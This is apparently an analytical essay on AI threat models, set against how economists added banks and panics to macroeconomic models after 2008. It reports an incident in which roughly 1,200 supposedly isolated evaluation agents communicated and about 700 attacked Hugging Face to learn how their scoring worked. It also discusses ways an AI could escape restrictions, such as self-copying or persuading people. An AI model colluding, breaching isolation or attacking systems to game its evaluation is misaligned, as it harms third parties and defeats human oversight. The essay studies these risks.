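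*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system seeks power and nothing collapses. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work. In the United States, wages have been about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content.

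If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to those that don't. Money stops flowing mainly to workers, so their choices as consumers count for less, and a state that taxes AI profits needs its citizens less. Companies can spend their wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which brings them more wealth. People might stay comfortable while losing their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food. Kulveit and colleagues add that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

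Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both accounts for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. People organize, strike, vote and fight, and he thinks the expectation of advanced AI could provoke major conflict before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that the same process weakens resistance, since AI companies could influence the governments and cultures that people would need in order to resist.

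A small invented model shows that this disagreement depends on how strong the resistance is and whether it starts early enough. Suppose AI systems' share of all income starts at 5 per cent and grows by a fifth each year. With no resistance, it passes 90 per cent after 16 years. If voters take back half of anything above 10 per cent each year, the share settles at 12.5 per cent. If their power to do this shrinks in proportion to the human share of income, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, it still settles at about 14 per cent. But if the share ever passes about 61 per cent, perhaps because voters were slow to react, resistance is too weak to stop it from rising to 100 per cent. So adding resistance to a model can prevent disempowerment without refuting the argument that it could happen.

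The claim that the loss would be permanent needs its own support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people can depend on AI without losing power over it, and that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and having no realistic way to regain it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for an early stage of the process in people's use of chatbots. It suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, the process could begin while people still hold the jobs.

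### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, published a brief investigation in August, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored.

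A model that treats such agents as separate would badly underestimate this. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking, the expected number of attackers would be about one. The power-seeking theorems and the off-switch game each contain a single AI system. Debate has two, but it relies on them working against each other. The AI systems in the race models and Jones's growth models don't make choices. The risk figure could include an event like this one, but nobody could have used it to predict that agents would act together.

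The proxy models fit the apparent motive better, since a system that maximizes a score benefits from knowing how its evaluators calculate that score. Christiano's story also includes systems that try to beat whatever test people apply. The principal-agent literature allows for the joint action, and Hanson lists easier coordination among agents as one thing that makes delegation harder. The incident is little evidence for or against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI systems to coordinate.

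It is also some evidence against relying on AI systems to keep one another in check. That evidence is limited because these agents all came from one company and were taking part in an evaluation, so they may have been far more alike than rival companies' systems would be.

The simplest way to add joint action to a model is to borrow from epidemiology and estimate how many others each agent recruits. If each recruits half another agent on average, one instigator leads to a group of about two. If each recruits 1.5 at first, and fewer as the supply of potential recruits runs out, an outbreak that takes hold among 1,200 agents ends with about 700 taking part. Testing agents one at a time would not show which recruitment rate was more accurate.

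## How economists put banks and crises into their models

The race models take the chance of disaster as given. The standard macroeconomic models of 2007 similarly treated financial trouble as a random rise in a risk premium. After 2008, economists modeled a cause for that rise. They added banks that could run short of capital, then made the same loss do more damage when banks were already weak, and finally made a panic possible. The resulting models can reproduce much of what happened in 2008, but economists built them after seeing those events.

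### Banks that run short of capital

In *A model of unconventional monetary policy*, Gertler and Karadi (2011) added banks between households and firms to a model of the Smets-Wouters type. Identical households have no reason to lend to one another, so Gertler and Karadi divided each family into workers and bankers. Bankers pass their banks' profits to their family, which deposits its savings in banks run by other families. Everyone in a family consumes the same amount, so a bank's losses never ruin any one person.

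Depositors limit how much a bank can borrow because the banker could steal from them. In the model, a banker can make off with 38 per cent of the bank's assets. The depositors would then close the bank and recover the rest. They therefore lend only as long as honesty pays:

value to the banker of staying in business ≥ 0.38 × assets

The left-hand side, the value of staying in business, depends on the bank's equity. Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that this value is 1.52 for each unit of equity. A banker with equity of 25 has 38 to lose, so depositors will let the bank hold assets of 100. If its loans then lose 5, equity falls to 20, the banker has only 30.4 to lose, and depositors will finance assets of only 80. The bank must sell 15 of its remaining 95. When all banks do this, asset prices fall and the banks lose more equity. This is partly offset because scarcer loans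 are more profitable, which gives bankers more to lose, so depositors will let them hold slightly more assets.

Gertler and Karadi simulated a crisis by reducing the quality of the economy's capital by 5 per cent. The banks' assets are four times their equity, so this alone would reduce their equity by about 20 per cent. Falling asset prices raise the loss to more than 50 per cent. Output is about 3 per cent lower at first and about 6 per cent lower later, and takes roughly five years to recover. If nothing limits what banks can borrow, the same shock causes only a modest decline in output.

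Gertler and Karadi chose the size of the shock to produce a downturn like the one that had just occurred, so the 6 per cent is not a successful prediction. They also set the ratio of banks' assets to equity at four, because the model's single banking sector had to represent borrowing in the whole economy. Investment banks before the crisis typically had a ratio of 25 to 30.

Gertler and Karadi's model was more useful for studying a policy that earlier models could not represent. During the crisis, the Federal Reserve lent directly in private credit markets, which makes no difference in a model where credit always flows freely. In their model, the central bank lends less efficiently than a private bank, but nobody fears that it will steal, so it can keep lending when private banks can't. Central bank lending equal to about 7 per cent of the capital stock made the simulated recession significantly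 milder.

Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki published a related model in 2010 in which banks also lend to one another. Duncan and Nolan (2017) explain in *Financial Frictions in Macroeconomic Models*, a review of this literature, that one number in the model sets how hard it is for a banker to steal money borrowed from other banks. Lending between banks works perfectly if such theft is impossible, but otherwise banks ration credit to one another as well.

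In Gertler and Karadi's model, deposits are always safe, so a bank can lose half its equity without any depositor panicking. The limit on borrowing also always binds in normal conditions, so banks have no spare capacity to absorb a loss, and even a small one forces them to cut lending.

### The same loss in good times and bad

Real banks usually hold more equity than their lenders require. Suppose again that lenders accept assets of up to 20 times equity, and that a bank has assets of 100 and equity of 8. The bank then takes three losses in a row, of 2 each.

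| | Equity after the loss | Assets after the loss | Most it can hold | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First loss of 2 | 6 | 98 | 120 | 0 |
| Second loss of 2 | 4 | 96 | 80 | 16 |
| Third loss of 2 | 2 | 78 | 40 | 38 |

A linear approximation around the starting point would predict no forced sales. To capture them, a modeller has to solve for the economy's behaviour in every condition it might reach, not only near its normal state.

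Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov put banks and crises into an influential model published in 2014. The model's economy behaves very differently deep in a crisis than in normal times, and it can stay in a crisis for long periods. They also described a *volatility paradox*, in which banks respond to smaller economic shocks by borrowing more, so the financial system can remain fragile. If they are right, the calm of the decades before 2007 was poor evidence that modellers could safely leave banks out.

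He and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *A Macroeconomic Framework for Quantifying Systemic Risk*, tried to quantify this kind of model. Their banks can raise equity freely up to a limit but not beyond it. A loss has little effect when banks are far from the limit, but the same loss causes a large fall in asset prices and investment when they are near it, because they expect that they might reach it and cut lending before they have to.

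Zhiguo He and Arvind Krishnamurthy divided American data from 1975 to 2016 into periods of bank distress and calm periods. They chose their model's parameters using only the calm periods, then checked the model against the distressed ones. It matched how much more strongly bank equity, investment and land prices moved together in distress. This is a better test than choosing a shock to fit a recession, although the sample contains only one major financial crisis. The model leaves out people's decisions about how much to work, so it can't be used to study unemployment.

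They then asked how likely a crisis, defined as a state in which the limit on bank equity binds, would have looked in 2007. They set the model's starting point to match credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers were paying, in the third quarter of that year.

| | Within two years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Assets are 3.77 times equity, as everyone believes | 16% | 44% |
| Assets are really 4.10 times equity, but everyone believes 3.77 | 30% | 57% |

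The second row includes borrowing that banks had kept off their balance sheets. The difference in leverage looks small, but nobody in the model accounts for it, so banks lend and investors set prices as if the system were safer than it is. If they know about the extra borrowing, they become more careful, and the probabilities rise much less.

Even the lower figure of 16 per cent improves considerably on models in which a banking crisis couldn't happen. But the estimate of 30 per cent depends on a leverage figure that few people had worked out in 2007. He and Krishnamurthy conclude that nobody could build a model in which credit spreads are as low as they were then and the probability of a crisis is high. That follows if investors in the model understand the risk correctly when they set spreads. In the paper's hidden-leverage case, the true probability is nearly twice what investors think.

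The model can also extend regulators' stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in an imagined recession. In the model, those losses reduce lending and asset prices, which causes further losses. The model then produces a probability of crisis instead of a single figure for lost capital.

### Panics as a possible outcome

*A Macroeconomic Model with Financial Panics* (Gertler, Kiyotaki and Prestipino, 2020) puts a bank run into a full model with investment, employment and sticky prices. Its banks resemble the shadow banks of 2008 and borrow for one quarter at a time. Households can own the same assets directly, but they manage them less well than banks do, and the more they hold, the worse they manage them. So if every bank has to sell at once, households will buy only at a low price.

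Whether a run is possible depends on one ratio:

recovery rate = value of the banks' assets in a fire sale ÷ what the banks owe

A run is possible only if this is below 1, as in the earlier example of the shadow banks. All depositors recover the same share in a run, so nobody has to rush to the front of a queue, as they do in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Each depositor runs because, once the others refuse to renew their loans, the fire sale wipes out the bank's equity. A banker with no equity has nothing to lose by stealing, so anyone who does renew will lose the money.

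High leverage makes a run more likely. Ignoring interest, if assets are 10 times equity, a run becomes possible when a fire sale would reduce the assets' value by more than 10 per cent. If assets are 20 times equity, the threshold is 5 per cent.

Gertler and colleagues show the effect by applying three small shocks in a row to the model, each reducing the quality of capital by about 0.6 per cent. One such shock couldn't make a run possible from normal conditions, but the third brings the economy just into the range where a run can happen. Investment then falls by a further 2.5 per cent if no run follows, and by a further 25 per cent if one does. With a run, the total fall in investment is 35 per cent, and output falls by 7 per cent.

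The model explains when a panic can happen but not what sets it off. A "sunspot", a random signal with no economic content, has a 15 per cent chance of occurring each quarter, and depositors run if they see it while a run is possible. After the first two shocks, the chance of a run in the next quarter is about 2 per cent, which means the chance that a run will be possible is about 13 per cent. Economists had replaced most of the old random shock with a mechanism, but the trigger was still random.

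Panics do much more damage in models with sticky prices, because real interest rates can't fall nearly as far afterward as they could if prices were flexible. Lower real rates would support spending and asset prices.

| | Sticky prices | Flexible prices |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of capital in a panic | 10% | 5% |
| Fall in investment in a panic | 35% | 22% |
| Fall in output in a panic | 7% | about half as much |
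| Third shock needed to make a panic possible | about 0.6% | about 4% |

The last row shows why an economist who added these banks to a model with flexible prices might have concluded that panics were too unlikely to worry about. The first three figures in the right-hand column come from forcing a panic on an economy where depositors would have had no reason to run.

To reproduce the 2008 crisis, Gertler and colleagues chose shocks that matched the fall in investment up to the third quarter of that year, then assumed a run in the fourth, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They had also set the parameters so that runs would occur about once every 25 years and reduce investment by 35 per cent, so the match with investment is unsurprising. The model also did fairly well on the paths of bank share prices, employment and consumption, which they had less control over. Without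 the run, the same shocks produce a much milder recession. This is good evidence that a panic could have caused the damage, though it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the panic. The simulated economy also recovers faster than the real one did, partly because the model leaves out household debt and the European debt crisis.

An extension of the model adds the boom before the crash. In early 2005, bankers hear that returns may soon be unusually high, most likely by mid-2007. They borrow to buy more assets, and bank debt rises by 10 per cent while output rises by only 0.3 per cent. The high returns never arrive, and by the end of 2008 the optimism has gone but the debt remains. The chance of being in the danger zone in the next quarter is then nearly 30 per cent, even without a bad shock. The bankers' errors in predicting credit spreads roughly match those of professional forecasters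 at the time, which is an independent check on this account. But Gertler and colleagues chose the strength of the optimism so that the economy would reach the danger zone in the last quarter of 2008.

The model also gives a reason for regulation. The chance of a run depends on the leverage of the whole system, so no single bank takes full account of the danger its own borrowing creates. *Credit Booms, Financial Crises and Macroprudential Policy* (2019) uses the same framework to study rules that would limit that danger.

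### What the revised models got right about 2008

A fairer test uses a model whose parts existed before the crisis, and at least one such model passes. In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2015) combined the Smets-Wouters model with the financial accelerator of Bernanke, Gertler and Gilchrist, and estimated the result on data up to the third quarter of 2008. Given the jump in credit spreads that autumn, the model projected a sharp contraction in output.

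The model also projected inflation of around 1 per cent. Core inflation fell from 2.2 per cent in 2007 to 1.2 per cent in 2009, according to *Why Didn't Inflation Collapse in the Great Recession?*, by Del Negro, Giannoni and colleagues (2014). Several economists had argued that models of this type must predict falling prices in such a deep recession. This one did not, because its prices depend on the costs firms expect in future, and firms expected monetary policy to bring those costs back up.

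With hindsight, the researchers knew to pick this model from the many available in 2008 and to give it data on credit spreads. The projection also came after the spreads had jumped, when the recession was already well under way. A central bank with this model could have recognized the depth of the recession some months earlier, which would have been valuable, but it would have had no warning of the panic.

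The banks in Del Negro and colleagues' model never fail. The spread rises because firms have borrowed more or because a random shock has made them riskier. Duncan and Nolan warn that models of financial frictions "are not necessarily models of financial crises", and this model is a clear example. A model can show output falling when spreads rise even if it includes nothing that would make spreads surge.

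Some economists also question the financial accelerator's foundations. Everyone can observe a recession, so borrowers and lenders could agree in advance that repayments will fall if one occurs. Other economists have shown that such contracts would largely cancel the accelerator in the original model. The accelerator therefore relies on people not signing an agreement that would benefit them. People do often fail to sign such agreements, but the model doesn't explain why.

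Adding finance to the models changed what economists thought caused ordinary recessions. In the Smets-Wouters model, changes in technology account for about 60 per cent of the ups and downs in output. In 2014, Christiano, Motto and Rostagno estimated a model that included financial frictions and shocks to how risky firms are. In their estimates, technology's share fell to 15 per cent and the risk shocks became the main cause. When they removed the financial parts and estimated the model again, technology regained its old share. The earlier model had apparently fitted the data by counting the effects of a missing cause as effects of technology. However, the risk shocks are themselves random, so the newer model doesn't explain why risk rises either.

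The historical evidence for the newer models is mixed. Duncan and Nolan describe a study by Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez that identified 87 credit booms and 47 crises across many countries. Of the crises, 34 came at the end of a boom, 8 during one and 5 without any boom. This fits a model in which borrowing makes panics possible. But 53 of the booms ended without a crisis, so borrowing alone is a poor predictor of crises. Productivity kept growing in those 53 booms but collapsed in the ones that ended in crisis.

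Another study in the review fits less well with the nonlinear models. Christina and David Romer used contemporary reports to grade financial distress in 24 advanced countries from 0 to 15 for the years 1967 to 2012. They found little sign that severe distress does disproportionately more damage than moderate distress. Both they and the panic model could be right, because their finding is about what happens after distress has begun, while the model mainly explains why a small shock sometimes starts a crisis but usually doesn't. Still, the finding suggests caution about assuming that the worst crises are always far worse than the model's average one.

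### Repair or replacement

In *Are DSGE models irreparably flawed?*, Brzoza-Brzezina and Suda (2021), two economists at Poland's central bank, argue that critics are attacking the models of the 1990s. They point out that a DSGE model does not have to assume a representative agent or rational expectations, or leave out the financial sector. A modeller can change any of these choices when necessary. The economists recommend adding features one at a time, because a model with banks, unemployment, carbon emissions and 194 foreign countries would give policy advice that nobody could explain.

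They concede that no model can handle every imperfection at once, and that economists have done little to test the assumption that people care only about consumption and leisure, although research on happiness shows that unemployment hurts people beyond the loss of income. For many questions, they would use a different kind of model. Their advice to add one feature at a time makes results easier to understand, but it can hide how features interact. In the panic model, fragile banks and sticky prices together make a panic far more likely than fragile banks alone.

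The economist Servaas Storm thinks DSGE models can't be repaired. In *Cordon of Conformity* (2021), he lists ten fundamental weaknesses of these models and recommends putting them in a museum. He was responding to a proposal by David Vines and Samuel Wills to build models with several possible equilibria, such as calm and crisis, and then incorporate them into larger DSGE models. Storm expects this to fail because it keeps the DSGE framework at the centre. Calm and a run are both equilibria in the panic model, which shows that the technical part of the proposal is feasible. But this doesn't resolve Storm's broader complaint that the framework is the wrong place to start.

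Stiglitz was more specific. He wanted a model to explain how "even a moderate shock has large macroeconomic consequences" and why there is a gap between the central bank's interest rate and the rates that households and firms pay. Christiano and colleagues replied that he had evidently not read the work on panics by Gertler and his co-authors. That reply was only partly fair in 2017, because the version they cited described a simple economy without the effects on investment and employment that made the 2008 crisis so costly. Gertler and colleagues added those effects in the 2020 article. By then, economists had largely met both demands, at least in research models.

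John Muellbauer would drop the requirement that models have microfoundations. In a 2018 article on the Bank of England's models, he and David Hendry argued for equations that fit the data closely and include household debt, house prices and the ease of getting credit. A rise in house prices, for example, increases spending more in a country where people can easily borrow against their homes. But a relationship estimated in one period may change when lenders or regulators change their behaviour.

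Agent-based models simulate many individual households, firms and banks that follow simple rules. Crises can emerge from their interactions without any assumption that markets balance. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues reported in 2023 that a detailed model of this kind forecast the Austrian economy about as well as standard methods, and researchers at the Bank of Canada have built one for Canada. Choosing the rules is difficult, because with enough of them a modeller can produce almost any outcome, and it can be hard to tell which rule caused it.

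Mainstream macroeconomists have recently joined the debate over expectations. Since the crisis, many economists have built models with unequal households. Brzoza-Brzezina and Suda explain that in the best known of these, by Greg Kaplan, Benjamin Moll and Giovanni Violante (2018), a rise in interest rates reduces spending partly by reducing employment and wages, and not mainly by persuading people to save. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025), Moll argues that it is unrealistic to assume, as these models do, that households have rational expectations.

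To predict next year's interest rate with rational expectations, a household has to predict how the wealth of every other household will change, because rich and poor people save differently. If a modeller sorts households into only 20 wealth groups and allows 10 possible sizes for each group, a household would need a plan for each of 10²⁰ situations, ignoring the constraint that the groups must add up to the whole population. Real people don't forecast this way, and computers can't solve the problem exactly either. Economists can avoid much of the difficulty if shocks are small, but Moll points out that it is most severe for questions such as financial crises, where large shocks and nonlinear effects matter. Gertler and colleagues could solve their panic model partly because its households are all alike.

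Moll wants an alternative that is easy to compute, agrees with evidence about what people expect, and still lets expectations respond when policy changes. He suggests using surveys of expectations or modeling households as learning from experience. Letting expectations respond to policy is probably the hardest requirement to meet. A 2006 survey, for instance, would have recorded people's confidence in house prices but not how a new lending rule might have changed it.

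### Central banks and the bank failures of 2023

Central banks have mostly added new models instead of replacing old ones. The Federal Reserve still has FRB/US. In 2025 the New York Fed was publishing regular forecasts from a DSGE model with credit spreads, closely related to the one that Del Negro and colleagues tested. Peter Karadi helped the European Central Bank build a DSGE model with banks based on his work with Gertler, but the ECB also relies on less theoretical models. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke advised the Bank of England to replace or thoroughly overhaul its main DSGE model. Models with full bank panics remain mainly research tools because they are slow to solve and have to be small.

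The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested these ideas. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022, its unrecorded losses on one set of bonds were about 15 billion dollars, nearly as much as its equity of about 16 billion, and more than 90 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. Customers withdrew 42 billion dollars on 9 March and tried to withdraw another 100 billion the next day. Two other sizeable American banks, Signature and First Republic, also failed that spring.

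The recovery rate in the panic model describes the bank's position well. If sold quickly, its assets would barely have covered its debts, so depositors without insurance had reason to run if they expected others to. But there is no sign that the revised macroeconomic models gave a warning. Gertler and colleagues model runs on the whole banking system and leave out runs on a single bank, on the grounds that depositors would move their money to another. Their simulated crises also begin with a fall in the quality of capital, whereas the bonds in 2023 were mostly safe and lost value because interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 had a similar gap, since it combined a deep recession with very low short-term rates.

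Simple accounting was more informative. Within days of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Erica Jiang and colleagues recalculated the value of American banks' assets at current prices. The total was about 2 trillion dollars below the recorded value, and they estimated that a tenth of banks had larger unrecorded losses than Silicon Valley Bank. A similar calculation could have been made months earlier from published reports. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and said that supervisors had seen weaknesses but failed to act forcefully enough.

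The models are more helpful in explaining why the panic didn't spread further. The government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. A bank that can borrow 100 against a bond worth 85 doesn't have to sell it at a loss, so its depositors have less reason to run. The American economy kept growing in 2023. That fits the assumption that runs on individual banks do little damage to the wider economy, but no one can know what would have happened without the rescue.

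## How to check a threat model for a missing cause

Economists learned what their models had left out from the 2008 crisis, but people who build threat models have to find the gap before a disaster. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) suggests a way to start, which is to take one argument that a disaster will happen, list the causes in it, and reject any model that can't represent all of them.

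### A rocket aimed at the Moon

In their example, Alice has built a rocket and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob expects it to miss because it points at the Moon's present position and is too slow to get there before the Moon moves. A model for evaluating Bob's argument must include the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement and the flight time. A model with a stationary Moon can't test his argument, even if it describes the engine well.

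Otherwise the model can be crude. Suppose the rocket flies in a straight line, unaffected by gravity. This report adds real figures to the example. The Moon is about 3,500 kilometres wide and moves about one kilometre a second, so it moves out of the path of a rocket aimed at its centre in a little under half an hour. To hit the Moon before then, the rocket would have to average more than 200 kilometres a second. The Apollo astronauts took about three days, and in that time the Moon moves about 260,000 kilometres. Leaving out gravity hardly matters, because Bob's argument succeeds by such a wide margin.

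The calculation also needs the Moon's width, which is not on the list of requirements. Kovarik and colleagues include a model with this gap to show that their check can rule a model out but can't show it is adequate. The check also can't reveal a cause that nobody has put into an argument.

Whether a model passes the check also depends on how the argument states the cause. A greenhouse model that assumes the gardener notices dry soil at a fixed rate passes if the worry is that she sometimes misses it. The same model fails if the worry is that she will go on holiday, because a fixed rate doesn't account for her absence.

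### What a model of extinction would need

Kovarik and colleagues apply the method to an argument that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it with unlimited power. They take no position on whether this is true or whether any system could become that powerful.

The argument has four steps. First, people can't state their values exactly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart, because almost anything can supply material or energy. Third, if it goes far enough, people die, because they depend on those surroundings. Fourth, restrictions fail against a sufficiently powerful system. The argument's example of this last step is a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, copy itself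 to a nearby computer, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

Each step produces a condition:

- The things people value must consist of simpler parts. If the AI just chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm", the model can't show how hard it is to specify the difference.
- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. Software for virtual conferences fails here, because the rooms and furniture on the screen are inert.
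- Some outcome must represent human extinction. A crashed boat in a racing game isn't enough.
- The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions. There could be other agents that respond to what it does, it could be able to copy itself, the restrictions could be physical objects in its world, or the world could work in ways its designer doesn't know about.

Two more conditions apply to any argument. First, the modeller must have chosen the model mainly because it represents the subject reasonably accurately. Chess is an accurate model of a game of chess. Someone could also treat it as a model of a war between two medieval kingdoms, in which the pieces are soldiers who die, but nobody designed it to be accurate about war. A theorist therefore can't use its accuracy as a model of the game to support a conclusion about deaths in war.

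The second condition is that the model should be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. A model that fails only this condition can still be useful for experiments.

### Rich enough to be informative, too complex to solve

The condition that a model be solvable conflicts with the other conditions, because each of them makes the model harder to solve. Suppose a room contains 100 objects and the AI can dismantle any of them. Each object is either whole or in pieces, so the room has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A modeller could reduce this to 101 states by treating the objects as interchangeable and recording only how many are whole, but the model would then omit which objects the AI dismantled. The argument depends on that information, because one object may be the off switch and another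 may be a person.

The real world meets every condition except solvability. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets the other conditions will be too complex to analyze rigorously. Running experiments instead might require building the dangerous systems. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be invisible to existing scientific methods, whether or not the danger is real.

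They offer this as a possibility but don't prove it. The limit also changes as methods improve. Economists in 2006 could not have solved the panic model that Gertler and colleagues published in 2020.

If the suspicion is right, it weakens Tyler Cowen's complaint that nobody has produced a model of how AI ends the world. Suppose someone thinks the danger has a 50 per cent chance of being real, and that a convincing model can exist only if it is. If researchers had a 90 per cent chance of finding such a model if the danger is real, their failure to find one should lower the 50 per cent to about 9. If such models are so hard to solve that researchers had only a 5 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 49. The missing model is not evidence of danger in either case.

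Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into independent parts and studying each with a manageable model. This is sensible, but people may wrongly assume that the parts are independent. Suppose one study finds that 10 per cent of AI systems learn a bad goal, and another finds that overseers miss 5 per cent of faulty work. Multiplying these gives 0.5 per cent as the share of systems that have a bad goal and escape notice. But if systems with bad goals hide their faults, overseers may miss 60 per cent of those cases, which raises the share to 6 per cent. The study of overseers therefore has to measure how often they miss faults in systems with bad goals, rather than in systems in general.

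### Four models against the conditions

The table applies the conditions to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy model, Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem, the off-switch game, and Armstrong and colleagues' race between teams. The judgements are mine, not those of Kovarik and colleagues.

| Condition | Proxy model | Power-seeking theorem | Off-switch game | Race model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
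| What people value consists of simpler parts | no | no | no | no |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost anything | partly | no | no | no |
| Some outcome represents extinction | only if an ignored feature is survival | no | only as a very low utility | yes |
| The AI has a way around restrictions | no | no | partly | no |
| Accuracy was the modeller's main aim | no | no | no | no |
| Experts can solve the model | yes | yes | yes | yes |

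Some of these judgements are debatable. In the proxy model, the robot can reduce any feature that its proxy ignores, but it can't alter the person or its own machinery. In the off-switch game, the robot can act without asking and the person responds to its proposals, but it can't persuade her or disable the switch. The theorem applies to any finite world with the right symmetry, so a theorist could in principle apply it to a much richer world than the usual examples. The answers on accuracy are "no" because each model seems designed mainly to isolate one incentive.

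All four models are solvable, but none comes close to meeting the other conditions. This fits the worry about complexity, but it is weak evidence because theorists tend to publish models they can solve.

A "no" in the table isn't necessarily a defect either, because most of the conditions come from one argument. Armstrong and colleagues examined a different one, that rivals will skimp on precautions because each would rather win. The race model has what is needed to evaluate that argument: several teams, precautions that slow them down, and a preference for winning. But it can't be used to evaluate a company's claim that competition is safe because customers prefer safe products, since precautions in the model never help a team win.

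### When a model reaches policy

A model that is good for exploring an idea can do harm when people use it to make decisions. Pfleiderer (2014), in *Camaleones*, the Spanish version of an essay on the misuse of models in finance and economics, calls some of these models chameleons. People present a chameleon's conclusion as a fact about the world, but when a critic questions its assumptions, they reply that it is only a model.

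*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage explaining how this happens. A theorist called Q publishes a model, and people begin to say that "Q shows that X". They should say Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions, but people leave out the assumptions as they repeat the claim. If a sceptic objects, defenders reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X is "innocent until proven guilty" and only data can refute it.

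One of Pfleiderer's examples is *Why High Leverage Is Optimal for Banks*, a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz. High leverage means borrowing a lot relative to equity. The paper's main model assumes that the bank's assets carry no risk, so funding them entirely with deposits is best. The earlier bank with assets of 100 and debts of 95 would be safe in such a model, because its loans could never lose 3. In 2013, *The Economist* reported that the two economists had shown that banks are better off with high leverage. Pfleiderer responds with an imaginary paper that recommends drinking alcohol during all waking hours, based on a model that leaves out liver disease and drunk driving.

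Pfleiderer's remedy is to put a model through a filter before applying it to the world. The user asks whether the model's assumptions fit what people already know, and whether it leaves out anything they have good reason to think is important. Pfleiderer thinks the need for tractability can justify an assumption in a theoretical paper but doesn't excuse a model from this check.

The filter can involve numbers. In one theory, short-term debt deters bank managers from threatening to stop working unless they get a huge bonus, because the threat would make depositors run. But JPMorgan lost 6.2 billion dollars on one trader's positions in 2012 without a run, so its chief executive could presumably have demanded a similar sum without causing one. He didn't, and Pfleiderer concludes that something other than short-term debt was restraining him.

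The off-switch game could easily become a chameleon, a model whose conclusions are applied to the real world without checking its assumptions. A company might say researchers have shown that a robot which is unsure what people want will let them switch it off. Applying the filter to that claim means checking whether the company's system shares its users' objective, whether its beliefs about them are reasonable, and how often they misjudge its plans. Alarming results need the same check. "Optimal policies tend to seek power" is a statement about counting rearranged rewards, so anyone who applies it to a product should explain why the product's goals would resemble a random rearrangement.

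Thorstad worries that policy has moved ahead of the arguments, citing the international summit Britain convened in 2023 and an AI safety bill California's legislature passed in 2024. But Thorstad doesn't show that anyone involved relied on a power-seeking theorem, and prominent researchers had also been warning about the danger directly, so this isn't a clear case of a chameleon.

Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply to Pfleiderer that economists should test doubtful models rigorously against data wherever possible, not filter them out in advance. A filter does depend on what its users already believe, and in 2006 many economists would have accepted a model without banks. But that model would probably have passed a statistical test on post-war data too. For catastrophes caused by AI, there are no data to test against, so a filter of some kind is hard to avoid.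 Its users should include people who have studied the omitted cause, which in 2006 would have meant someone who worked on bank runs.

### How far the comparison with macroeconomics holds

The most useful lesson from 2008 is that economists already knew about the missing cause. Diamond and Dybvig had modeled bank runs, but their work was in a separate literature from the models of monetary policy. AI research is similarly divided. The off-switch game assumes that the robot wants what the person wants, while experiments on goal misgeneralization show that training can produce a system with a different goal. The race models represent disaster as a probability, and other researchers study how an AI system might cause a disaster. A theorist could combine these pieces without waiting for a new discovery.

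Economists also found that adding a missing part to a model is not enough if the solution method hides its effect, as linearization hid bank runs. AI theorists often solve a model by finding the optimal policy, which can hide the effect of training. If a modeller adds a training process to the greenhouse model but still solves for the optimal policy, the solution is to mist the probe, even if the trained controller would almost never have tried misting. This makes the model too alarming. A modeller can detect such problems by changing the new part and solving the model again. If the solution stays the same whether the controller tried misting a thousand times in training or never, the method probably hides the effect of training.

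Pfleiderer also cites the economist Ricardo Caballero's complaint that macroeconomists mistook the precision of DSGE models about their own world for precision about the real one. Readers could make the same mistake with the ratio of 18 to 6 in the power-seeking example or the error rate of 1.2 per cent in the hotel example, since both figures are exact only given the assumptions.

The comparison with economics is weaker here because AI theorists have less evidence. Economists had the Great Depression and many other banking crises to study, and after 2008 they could adjust their models until the models reproduced the crash. AI theorists have incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which are informative but far smaller than the catastrophes in their models. A record without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 similar systems have operated without a catastrophe,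 a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the chance per system is below about 0.3 per cent. But AI systems keep changing, and if only the ten newest are similar enough to the next one to count, the same calculation rules out only chances above about 26 per cent.

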